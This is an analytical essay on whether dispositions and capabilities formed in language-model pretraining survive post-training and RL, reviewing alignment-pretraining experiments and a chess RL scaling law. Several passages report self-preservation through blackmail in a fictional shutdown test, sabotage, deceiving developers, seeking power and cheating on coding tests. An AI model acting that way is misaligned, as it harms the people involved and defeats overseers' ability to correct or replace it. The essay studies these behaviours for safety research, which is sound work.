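The gap between A and B halves in percentage points, stays the same as a ratio, and shrinks moderately in odds. The odds are the rate divided by one minus the rate, so a rate of 40% gives odds of 0.67 and a rate of 10% gives 0.11. Ratios of rates depend on which outcome is counted. The share of conversations without flattery rises from 60% to 80% in A and from 90% to 95% in B, so the ratio of B's share to A's falls from 1.5 to 1.19. Odds ratios don't have this problem, because swapping the outcomes only inverts the ratio.

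Statisticians know well that whether two factors interact can depend on the scale of measurement. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines the absence of an interaction separately for differences, log probabilities and log-odds. In a simulation in the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), taking logarithms removes an interaction, as it removed the complementarity between early and late investment in children.

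Thresholds can create the same illusion. *Ordinal Complementarity* (Almuzara, García-Vázquez and Mullins, 2026) describes a case in which children's later skill is the sum of early skill, investment and random noise, with no complementarity. Finishing high school requires passing a low skill threshold, and finishing college requires passing a high one. Investment then raises the chance of finishing high school most for weak students, because strong students would finish anyway. It raises the chance of finishing college most for strong students, because weak students are unlikely to finish with or without it.

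Misbehaviour in a model could work similarly. Suppose that a model misbehaves whenever a hidden tendency plus normally distributed noise exceeds a threshold, and that post-training lowers the tendency by one standard deviation of the noise in every model. The rate of misbehaviour falls from 50% to 16% in a model that starts at the threshold, from 99.9% to 97.7% in one that starts three standard deviations above it, and from 2.3% to 0.1% in one that starts two below it. Measured in percentage points, post-training appears to work well only on the first model, even though it lowered the tendency equally in all three. The changes in log-odds would be equal only if the noise followed a logistic distribution.

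Epidemiologists generally judge whether two exposures interact biologically by checking whether their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, according to *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction* (2023). That convention supports comparing the models in percentage points. Measured this way, post-training prevents 200 incidents per 1,000 conversations in model A and only 50 in model B. If researchers publish all four rates, readers can use whichever scale suits their purpose.

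Some interactions remain under any change of scale. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007), a review, calls an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. No transformation can make the effects additive if a treatment helps one group on average and harms another. This seems to have happened in the knowledge tests of Akter and colleagues, where the baseline's average fell from 47 to 39 during post-training while the strong model's rose from 54 to 65. If the change in testing method didn't cause the baseline's fall, this is amplification on every scale.

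For outcomes that vary by degree, such as a toxicity score, Almuzara and colleagues propose a stricter test. They compute D for the share of outcomes above each possible threshold, and accept complementarity only if D is never negative. The conclusion then holds however one values the different degrees. A behaviour that either occurs or doesn't has only one threshold, so the test reduces to D in percentage points. When they applied the test to the survey that Cunha and colleagues had used, cognitive skill and investment were neither complements nor substitutes in early childhood, and came very close to being substitutes at school age. This seriously challenges the view that complementarity grows as children get older.

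### What training can do and what developers choose

In families, a gap between two children also depends on how the parents respond to it. Almond and Mazumder call parental investment reinforcing if it favours the child with the better start, and compensating if it favours the other child. They describe a Chilean study by Bharadwaj, Eberhard and Neilson, in which the effect of birth weight on test scores stayed about the same from first to eighth grade between twins but gradually declined between ordinary siblings. Survey answers suggested that parents invested more in the sibling with the lower birth weight but treated twins alike. The decline among siblings may therefore reflect the parents' efforts, and the underlying disadvantage may be as persistent as it was in twins.

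Researchers disagree about whether most parents reinforce differences between their children or compensate for them. Almond and Mazumder think the evidence points mainly towards reinforcement, whereas *Reinforcement or compensation*, a study of Ethiopian siblings, finds that parents compensate slightly.

Developers test a model and add training to compensate where it does badly. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (2026) notes that post-training often fills gaps left by pretraining, and argues from a mathematical model that the best examples for this are ones that are hard for the pretrained model. Suppose a company keeps training each of its models until it flatters users in fewer than 5% of conversations. The released models will then have similar rates of flattery, even if one needed ten times as much correction as another. The amount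 of correction each model needed is therefore better evidence of pretraining's lasting influence than the final rates are.

An experiment on what training can do should therefore treat models like the Chilean twins and give them the same post-training. In RL, however, the same recipe can correct models by different amounts. A group of eight answers to a prompt provides a signal only if their rewards differ. If model A flatters users 40% of the time on every prompt and model B does so 10% of the time, about 98% of A's groups will contain both flattering and non-flattering answers, compared with 57% of B's. A therefore gets more correction because it flatters more often. This is still an effect of the training method, since nobody chose to treat A differently, but it gives RL a built-in tendency to compensate.

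### Where the analogy breaks down

In the economists' model, more skill is always better, and early and late investment both increase it. Post-training, however, often tries to reduce a tendency that pretraining created. If good behaviour counts as the skill, both stages can again be treated as increasing it, but complementarity would then imply that correction works least well on the models that behave worst. That may be false, because a model trained on a lot of toxic text might distinguish it more sharply and so be easier to correct. Researchers have tested this possibility by adding toxic text to pretraining.

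Cunha and Heckman also assume that extra investment never reduces skill, but extra training can reduce a model's skill. When Akter and colleagues doubled the mixed-quality fine-tuning data for one model, its mathematics average fell from 28.4 to 23.5, although its overall average hardly changed. Every stage alters the same weights, so later training can overwrite what earlier training built, and how much it overwrites depends partly on the method. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites research in which RL on a model's own answers favoured solutions close to the starting model in KL divergence, which reduced forgetting. Children's skills can fade without new teaching, but a stored model's weights change only when someone trains it again, so any fadeout in a model must come from further training or from a change in how people test it.

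The cost of waiting is different too. The stages of training are only months apart, so the interest rate hardly matters, and the relevant costs are compute and data. Adding a small amount of data before pretraining starts can be cheap, since it replaces other text. Changing that data after the run means repeating the run, and Akter and colleagues used 512 high-end processors to pretrain a model of only 8 billion parameters. Cunha and Heckman describe a similar asymmetry for families. If early and late investment are strong complements, an unexpected subsidy for teenagers' education does little for poor families whose children are already teenagers, but parents who learn of it before a child is born can adjust their investment at both stages.

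A developer who discovers a problem after pretraining is in much the same position as the parents of a teenager, except that the developer can start again or switch to another base model. Much of the case for helping disadvantaged children rests on fairness to them, but a developer has no comparable reason to spend more on the worse of two base models.

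## Do differences made in pretraining survive post-training?

Tice and colleagues trained four base models on text that differed only in its content about AI. They then gave all four the same post-training and measured the gaps between them again. Post-training narrowed two of the gaps and reversed another. Other teams have since tried similar training on larger models and with reinforcement learning, with mixed results.

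### The alignment pretraining experiment

Tice and colleagues use "alignment prior" to mean the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model brings to post-training and draws on when a prompt tells it to act as a particular character. The same base model can therefore have a good prior as an AI assistant and a bad one as a film villain.

The four models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. To remove most discussion of AI from one model's text, the team searched for a long list of terms, including "RLHF" and "HAL 9000", and replaced the 9% of pretraining documents that matched. Two of the other models trained in both stages on the synthetic documents, which included news articles, research papers and stories. For each question drawn from an article or similar source, there were about 2,800 documents in which the AI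 behaved well and about as many in which it behaved badly.

Post-training followed the Olmo 3 recipe without its RL stage, with two passes through 2.15 million example conversations and then DPO on roughly 260,000 pairs of answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option on the questions with matching documents. The team tested the post-trained models with several system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation).

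| Training text | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, "You are an AI assistant" | Post-trained, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

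The often-quoted result of 34% against 9% comes from the last column. That column is a poor match for the base rates because the base models' prompts had no instruction to be harmless. The column without a system prompt is a better match. The "AI assistant" column is also a reasonable comparison, since the base models' prompts began with a statement that they were an AI.

Post-training offset part of the difference between the model trained with documents about well-behaved AI and the ordinary model. Before post-training, the first model was 35.5 percentage points below the second. Afterwards it was 21.7 points below without a system prompt and 28.6 below with the "AI assistant" prompt, so 61% and 81% of the gap remained. The odds ratio between the two models also fell, from 8.0 to 3.5 and 4.9 respectively. On the textbook questions, which had no matching documents, the gap shrank from 33.7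 points to 19.6 without a system prompt and 29.2 with the prompt. Removing discussion of AI had a less durable effect. Its advantage of 13.8 points shrank to 4.1 without a system prompt and 9.6 with the prompt.

This much carry-over is less impressive because the post-training hardly addressed the behaviour the questions measure. Its safety examples mostly taught the models to refuse dangerous or toxic requests, while the questions test whether an AI would deceive its developers or seek power. The ordinary model's rate fell by only 10 points, or by 4 with the "AI assistant" prompt. Preference data about deception and power-seeking might have closed much more of the gap.

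A model can also reach a low misalignment rate without documents about well-behaved AI. A finished Olmo 3 7B model, made before the documents existed, chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time when tested without a system prompt. Its training differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show which differences mattered.

How much of a difference survived post-training also depended on the trait. On a personality questionnaire, the base model trained with documents about well-behaved AI scored lower for Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the ordinary base model. Post-training removed most of the differences between the models on such traits.

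### Results that are hard to explain

Post-training made the best model slightly worse, raising its rate from 9.2% to 13.2%. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between their documents and the safety data. The result would also fit a simpler explanation, that training several models on the same conversations pulls their rates towards a common level, lowering high rates and raising low ones.

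The model trained on documents about misbehaving AI began 6 points above the ordinary one and finished 8 points below it, or 14 below with the "AI assistant" prompt. It also finished lower on the textbook questions, where the two base models had started level. A pull toward the same level for both models can't explain these results. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target, as may also happen with toxic text.

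There are reasons to be cautious about this reversal. The model's misalignment had already dropped sharply at the start of midtraining, even though its data still contained the same share of documents about misbehaving AI, and the team found no obvious mistake that would explain the drop. The ordinary model also came from an earlier project, while the team pretrained the other three. Of the four, the ordinary model had the strongest tendency to pick whichever option came first. Averaging over both orders counts such picks as misaligned half the time, which can make a fairly well-behaved model look worse. For example, if a model picks the first option 60% of the time because a fifth of its answers depend only on position, a misalignment rate of 31% on its other answers becomes 35% overall. This position bias could account for part of the reversal but not all of it.

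The team also tried adding the documents late, starting from the ordinary model's pretraining checkpoint. Some models were trained on them only during midtraining. Others were trained on an extra 1 billion tokens after midtraining, half documents and half repeated midtraining data. Both methods used about 500 million tokens of documents, compared with 5.5 billion for the models trained on them throughout. The rates after post-training were measured without a system prompt.

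| When the documents appeared | Well-behaved AI: base | Well-behaved AI: post-trained | Misbehaving AI: base | Misbehaving AI: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary model) | 44.7% | 34.9% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| After midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Documents about well-behaved AI changed the base model more when they were added late than when they appeared throughout, but less of the change lasted. They gave the base model a 35.5-point advantage over the ordinary one when they appeared throughout and a 43.8-point advantage when they came after midtraining. After post-training, 61% of the first advantage and 45% of the second remained. When the documents appeared only in midtraining, 28% remained. Ranking these methods by their base models alone would therefore have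 given the wrong order.

Adding documents after midtraining worked nearly as well, with a final rate of 15.2% against 13.2%, and used less than a tenth of the documents. The case for midtraining alone is weaker. Its share of the benefit ranges from 49% without a system prompt to 81% with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" one, though Tice and colleagues say it captures most of it. Nobody has explained why the effect of the same 500 million tokens should last longer when they come slightly later and are more concentrated.

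The late models also show that the reversal isn't general. Those trained on late documents about misbehaving AI remained about 10 points above the ordinary model after post-training, even though post-training corrected them more. Their log-odds fell by 0.9 and 1.2, compared with 0.4 for the ordinary model, so the larger correction wasn't just a result of measuring in percentage points.

Each condition had only one training run, at a cost of about $35,000. The published margins of error, mostly 1 to 2 points, come from varying the wording of the questions and the order of the options, so they don't include the variation between runs. A 2-point difference between two methods is therefore weak evidence of a real effect, though a 20-point difference is hard to dismiss. The team also left out RL, which is now a large part of training the strongest models. They fine-tuned the finished models on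 another 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and code, and the rates stayed close to their levels after post-training.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data between two models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used two existing base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, instead of pretraining their own. The standard fine-tuning data for OLMo is Tulu-2, which consists of conversations with an assistant, and for T5 it is Flan, a collection of over a thousand language tasks. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset separately, which they call cross-tuning, and repeated each combination with three random seeds, producing twelve models.

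They then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists study in people. In one test, the model chooses what share of a budget to allocate. In a second version, it first answers whether it intends to allocate more than 74%, a number that should be irrelevant. If its choices are higher in the second version, the model shows anchoring. Each bias is scored from −1 to 1, where 0 means the irrelevant detail had no consistent effect.

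Models with the same base had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same data, such as Flan. The team measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when each model is much closer to its own group than to the other. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base and 0.028 when they grouped them by fine-tuning data. In a more detailed comparison, which used the answers to individual scenarios, the scores were 0.066 and 0.034. All four scores are low, so the groups overlapped a lot. Individual biases also varied between seeds, and some that were strong in one run nearly vanished in another.

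In the swap, changing the base model altered the pattern of biases more than changing the fine-tuning data did. The swap can't show what in pretraining was responsible, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in training text. The result also depends on how different the two datasets were and how strong the fine-tuning was. The team cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. More intensive fine-tuning might have had a larger effect. The team partly addressed this by testing versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fully fine-tuned on the same two datasets, and those models also grouped by base.

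We also need the base models' scores to tell whether fine-tuning amplified or offset a difference. On one test of whether believable conclusions sway a model's judgement of valid arguments, the OLMo base model scored 0.04 and the T5 base model −0.03, so neither had a noticeable bias. After their usual fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50, so a barely visible difference had become large. The two models had been fine-tuned on different data, which could have caused this, but when Itzhak and colleagues swapped the datasets, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones.

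Itzhak and colleagues interpret this as a latent bias formed in pretraining that fine-tuning brings out. The base models may instead have been too poor at answering the questions for any bias to show. Either way, base models that get similar results on a test may respond quite differently to the same fine-tuning.

### Larger models and reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tests the documents from Tice and colleagues on a stronger model. The researchers started with three copies of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI, trained another on the same amount about misbehaving AI, and left the third unchanged. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks.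 The researchers left out safety training so that it couldn't hide the effect of the documents.

On the original two-option questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. The difference therefore survived a substantial amount of RL, but it mostly disappeared on tests that looked less like the documents. In ordinary chat, the two models trained on documents scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the model trained without them. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did better on a blackmail scenario, while the one trained on documents about misbehaving AI did better on a test of concern for human well-being. In tasks where the models acted as agents, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three models' averages were indistinguishable.

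OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document made the models more alert to the subject of AI misbehaviour, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. The models may instead have become better at recognising tests. In either case, a two-option question can exaggerate how much of a disposition survives, because it measures behaviour in almost the same situation the early text described. The result doesn't show that RL erased a broader difference, since the researchers may never have created one.

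Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports much better results with different documents. Its older model Claude Opus 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test where it works as a company's email agent and learns that an employee who plans to shut it down is having an affair. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about admirable AIs. None of these texts dealt specifically with blackmail. Together, they cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, measured after a small amount of ordinary chat training.

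They then applied RL to four versions of a small Claude model, using tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. Three of the versions had already been trained on documents about the constitution. Those three kept their advantage throughout RL, while the version without documents also improved. Kutasov and colleagues describe this as a positive interaction between the documents and RL, "resulting in a qualitatively better final model". But the final model would also be better if the earlier advantage had simply persisted and RL had improved all four versions equally.

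The two companies' experiments differ in too many ways for us to tell why their results disagree. OpenAI's documents described what an AI did in particular dilemmas, while Anthropic's explained a whole character and the reasons behind it. Anthropic's RL also rewarded good behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers. Fiction alone doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because Tice and colleagues added stories about kind AIs to midtraining and found that they had much less effect than documents about the tested situations.

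Kutasov and colleagues also argue that early dispositions reappear in situations where safety training gave the model little guidance. There, the model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of an AI, much of which came from science fiction. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's safety training consisted of chat, so it gave the model little guidance on how to act as an agent with tools. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in a sabotage test when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits their explanation, since safety training had shaped a character named Claude. Their explanation would also help to explain the high carry-over in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, whose post-training included little about deception or power-seeking.

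Some differences survive post-training that deals with the same behaviour. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on text that included rewritten harmful passages and examples of refusals. The models differed only in when this material first appeared. All of them then had the same instruction training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. The models that first saw the material 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were often the safest before instruction training, and often remained the safest after it.

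### How the later data affects what survives

Post-training can support what a model learned earlier, contradict it, or not address it. Recent experiments that vary this have found large effects.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. For some models, they added a short first-person comment to about a tenth of the documents, judging the passage by a written constitution. The comments followed a marker that also preceded the finished models' own answers. All the models were then trained on the same 300,000 example conversations, whose answers expressed the same character as the comments. On moral dilemmas that neither stage had covered, the model trained with comments from the start chose the risky option about 18 points less often than the model pretrained without them. For models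 with 1.7 billion parameters pretrained on 100 billion tokens, the difference was only about 2 points.

Minder and colleagues then replaced the answers in the conversations with the original ones from public datasets, leaving the users' messages unchanged. On the dilemmas, switching back to the matching answers improved the model trained with comments much more than it improved the ordinary model. This comparison directly measures the difference in differences, and it shows that the stages complement each other. The early comments helped on the dilemmas only when later training taught the same character. The effect was much smaller on two other measures, choosing the answer that complied with the constitution and resisting attempts to extract harmful answers.

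Adding more safety data had little effect on the models' results on the dilemmas. When the team varied the share of safety examples in the conversations from none to 60%, the model trained with comments from the start kept its lead. Those examples mainly concerned harmful requests, so this is another case of a disposition surviving later training that was mostly about something else. Comments that appeared only in midtraining brought no improvement on the dilemmas, whereas the late documents in the experiment by Tice and colleagues did help. Those documents described the same situations as the questions, which may be why so few were enough.

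When later training data is consistent with more than one value, earlier training can determine which one a model learns from it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a base model on different documents. One set explained certain cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, which expressed the cheese preferences without giving reasons. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Each held its value more strongly than a copy trained only on its documents, so the shared fine-tuning appears to have widened the difference between them. The results are averages over four training seeds, which makes this one of the better-supported cases of amplification.

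The same method reduced harmful actions in scenarios like the blackmail test. Li and colleagues trained two open models on documents explaining why an AI should accept being replaced, then fine-tuned them on simple conversations. The rate fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning without the documents, even on answers that included written reasoning, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

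They also measured how much extra fine-tuning it took to replace the documents. For Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuning alone needed about 40 times as many examples to do as well as fine-tuning with the documents. For Qwen3-32B, it needed about 60 times as many, or 10 times as many if the examples included reasoning. With enough examples that included reasoning, fine-tuning alone made up for the missing documents, and both methods brought the rate close to zero. A harder test might still show a difference between the methods, because a rate near zero leaves little room for either to do better.

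*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when later data contradicts the documents a model was trained on earlier. In its invented world, an AI assigns trading runs to ships' crews and can either choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that shares out the work fairly. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents describing AI dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter required the cheapest crew. When the charter later required a different crew from the cheapest one, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers, with the same fine-tuning, chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

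The team then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the documents. The first model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the second model's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. These drops are less surprising than they may seem, because the other 98% of the assignments fitted both motives and only these 164 favored one over the other. The 164 also came from the same task the team used for testing. Even so, developers can't easily guarantee that a large fine-tuning set contains no such examples.

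Fine-tuning on direct examples could also erase the difference the documents had made. In another version, the team fine-tuned models on assignments that demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. Models with and without the charter documents then followed those five rules equally well. On the two rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19% to 53% and that of a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, from 26% to 37%. As in Anthropic's account, the early training mattered most where later training gave no guidance.

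The effect of the charter documents also depended on the post-training method. Using another Gemma model, Baines and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with RL on assignments that fitted both motives. After supervised fine-tuning, the documents raised the rate of following the charter by 34 points. After RL without written reasoning, they raised it by only 8 points, and the models with and without the documents both came to prefer the cheapest crew. Most conditions in these experiments had a single training run, and the invented task is much simpler than real work. Still, the result suggests that differences that survive supervised fine-tuning and DPO may not survive RL.

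A model's stated values may not reveal such a change. After the 164 contradictory examples, GLM-4.5-Air usually chose the cheapest crew, but its answers in conversation still described the charter's rules correctly and, about as often as before, stated a preference for them over profit.

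## Does more pretraining raise the return to reinforcement learning?

Longer pretraining might make the same amount of RL more effective, which would be dynamic complementarity, or it might only give the model a head start, with RL adding the same amount however long pretraining lasted. These possibilities are easier to tell apart for capabilities than for dispositions, because a program can check answers on capability tests and researchers can measure small gains.

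### A small training pipeline in chess

Most research groups cannot afford to repeat the pretraining and RL of a language model dozens of times. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on chess instead. They wrote each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of only 81, so that very small models could learn the game. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next token in games people had played on the website Lichess.

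Fine-tuning taught the models to write out candidate lines of play before choosing a move. To make the examples, the team sampled several continuations of each position from a pretrained model, arranged them as a tree, and used a chess engine to pick the best line as the answer. The last stage was RL on puzzles with a single correct solution, with a reward of 1 for finding every move and 0 for any mistake.

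The team applied RL to 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, using the same fine-tuning recipe for all. The models came in four sizes between 20 million and 680 million parameters. The team tested each combination repeatedly during RL to measure how puzzle success changed with RL compute. The main analysis uses 554 puzzles of intermediate difficulty, because the stronger models solved nearly all the easy ones and no model solved many of the hardest.

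### The joint law

One formula summarises the curves:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles that a model solves on a single attempt (its pass@1) after RL. C is the compute used for RL, measured in arithmetic operations, and C_ref is a reference amount that Shen and colleagues set at 10²⁰ operations. When C equals C_ref, the second term is zero, so f(L) is the model's pass@1 after 10²⁰ operations of RL.

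L is the pretraining loss, the average of −ln(p) over games outside the model's training data, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. The function f falls exponentially as the loss rises. With the published coefficients, a loss of 0.55 corresponds to a score of about 14%, and a loss of 0.50 to about 24%.

The slope g is the gain in score each time RL compute rises tenfold. It depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of pretraining tokens, T:

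g(N, T) = a + b log₁₀ T + c log₁₀ N

When Shen and colleagues refitted the law four times, leaving out a different model size each time, b stayed between 0.016 and 0.019 and c between 0.004 and 0.014. With b in this range, a model with ten times as many pretraining tokens gains about 1.7 percentage points more from every tenfold increase in RL compute.

If one model has ten times the pretraining tokens of another the same size, and both get a hundred times more RL, the f terms cancel in the difference in differences because they don't depend on RL. This leaves D = 1.7 × 1 × 2 = 3.4 points. A positive D is dynamic complementarity in a capability. The slopes also had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of pretraining tokens, which shows the interaction without the full formula. The correlation probably reflects a real effect of pretraining, because the team chose the token counts itself.

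The law fits fairly well. When the team predicted each run from the other 35, the typical error was about 2 percentage points. The error rose to almost 5 points when they predicted the 680-million-parameter models from the smaller ones, and the slope was harder to predict than the level.

Part of the complementarity probably arises because a group of attempts provides a signal for RL only if it includes both successes and failures. With eight attempts per group, a model that solves a puzzle 1% of the time produces such a group about 8% of the time, compared with 57% for a model that solves it 10% of the time. Better pretraining therefore gives RL more usable attempts for the same compute.

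The choice of scale could also explain some of the higher return. Shen and colleagues derive their straight line as a local approximation to an S-shaped curve, which is steepest midway between the starting score and the ceiling. A model with more pretraining might have a higher slope only because it is further up the curve. A rise from 10% to 18% is eight times as large in percentage points as a rise from 1% to 2%, but in log-odds both are about 0.7. On the easiest puzzles, where the 200-million- and 680-million-parameter models were already near the top, their slopes were low.

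The estimated ceilings are harder to attribute to scale. For the 20-million-parameter models, whose curves had begun to level off, the team estimated the score that unlimited RL would produce. It ranged from 12% to 47% across ten models and was generally higher for those with a lower pretraining loss. If these estimates are right, no amount of RL would let the weakest of these models catch up with the best, as in the economists' two-period model when the substitution parameter is negative. But the estimates extrapolate well beyond the measured runs and cover only the smallest models.

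### Dividing a compute budget

By the usual approximation, each token takes six operations per parameter in pretraining and ten in RL, because in RL the model first has to generate the token and a reference copy has to score it. Shen and colleagues looked for the split of compute between the two stages that gave the best score at each total budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Their fitted law gives a similar trend across model sizes, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million, although the predicted score changes little near the best split.

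Pretraining makes RL more productive, but it should still receive a shrinking share of the compute budget because it has diminishing returns. Doubling the chess data removes about 38% of the loss that more data could still remove, so each doubling reduces the loss by less than the one before, and it takes twice as much compute. RL has diminishing returns too, since each further gain of g takes ten times the compute.

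At the best split, moving a little compute from one stage to the other doesn't change the score, so the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute equals the ratio of the gains from a 1% increase in each. When the best share for RL was 5%, a 1% increase in pretraining would have raised the score about 19 times as much as a 1% increase in RL. When the best share was 32%, it would have raised the score only about twice as much. By then the remaining gains from a lower loss had shrunk, and the longer pretraining had raised the slope of RL. The economists' two-period formula can't reproduce this shift, because its best ratio of early to late investment is the same at every budget.

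RL's share grows only when models are scored on a single attempt. In the larger models, pass@16 hardly changed during RL and sometimes fell slightly, and additional pretraining often raised it more.

To check the pattern outside chess, the team pretrained a language model with about 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a collection of mathematical web text. They took 14 versions saved during pretraining, from 10 billion tokens onwards, and gave each the same fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems. Versions with more pretraining scored higher after RL and improved faster, with the slope rising almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. This makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to chess, but all 14 versions came from one pretraining run at one model size, so the experiment can't separate the effect of tokens from that of loss.

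### Sharpening or discovery

If RL only made a model's existing successes more frequent, it would be easy to understand why more pretraining would raise the return to RL. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RL mostly does this. They compared open models before and after RL on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, allowing each model up to hundreds of attempts per problem. The RL models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as attempts increased. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when both had 128 attempts.

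Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The team read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school arithmetic problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The base models also already gave reasonable probability to the solutions that the RL models wrote. By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers extended the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit for RL as developers then practised it, but suggest that longer training or interaction with an environment might change this.

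A chess position has a limited number of legal moves, so researchers can estimate the probability that the chess models give each one. If RL only sharpened the fine-tuned model, raising all its move probabilities to the same power α and rescaling them to add up to 1 would reproduce the RL model. For one model with 50 million parameters, the best α after 750 steps of RL was 1.35, but this transformation removed only 17% of the measured divergence between the two models. RL had sharpened the model on average, but it had also changed the move probabilities differently in different positions.

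On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% into the top three. It also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already preferred, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. In one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. RL eventually made the right move the model's first choice, but another wrong move kept a substantial probability.

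These opposite changes can explain why pass@k barely moves or even falls. If RL cuts the success rate on a problem from 1% to 0.1% by strengthening a wrong answer, pass@256 drops from 92% to 23%, which can cancel a gain on another problem. The changes are weaker evidence that RL creates new abilities. A move with a 3% probability has a 39% chance of appearing in 16 attempts, so the model may already have been able to produce a move that was "nearly absent".

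Experiments on combining skills are better evidence for discovery. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and co-workers (2025) in which models first learned individual functions such as f and g but never saw the combination f(g(x)). RL then taught them the combination, and they could use it in new settings. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After RL, their models could handle more numbers than they had trained on, and expressions with structures they hadn't seen.

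*Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of ordinary problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. After RL on these pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model had 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. These are averages over single attempts, so they would also rise if RL had only made rare successes more frequent.

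### The starting state of the model

RL can't always teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended a model's ability to chain calculations only if fine-tuning had already included some short chains. Without them, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each calculation separately. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a similar pattern with data structures such as lists and search trees. RL on single insertions and deletions hardly improved performance on mixed sequences of them, whereas RL on whole sequences improved performance on both the sequences and the single operations. Errors accumulate in a long sequence, so a model that gets 98% of steps right completes only about two thirds of 20-step tasks. Training on single steps also doesn't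 prepare a model for the intermediate results it must carry forward.

Qu argues that what RL can do depends on two properties of the starting model. One is solution support, the chance that the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. The other is primitive coverage, how reliably the model performs each required step separately. When both are high, RL can amplify existing solutions. When coverage is high but support is low, the model can perform the steps but rarely combines them, and RL may or may not find the combination. When both are low, the model probably needs to learn the missing steps from other training first.

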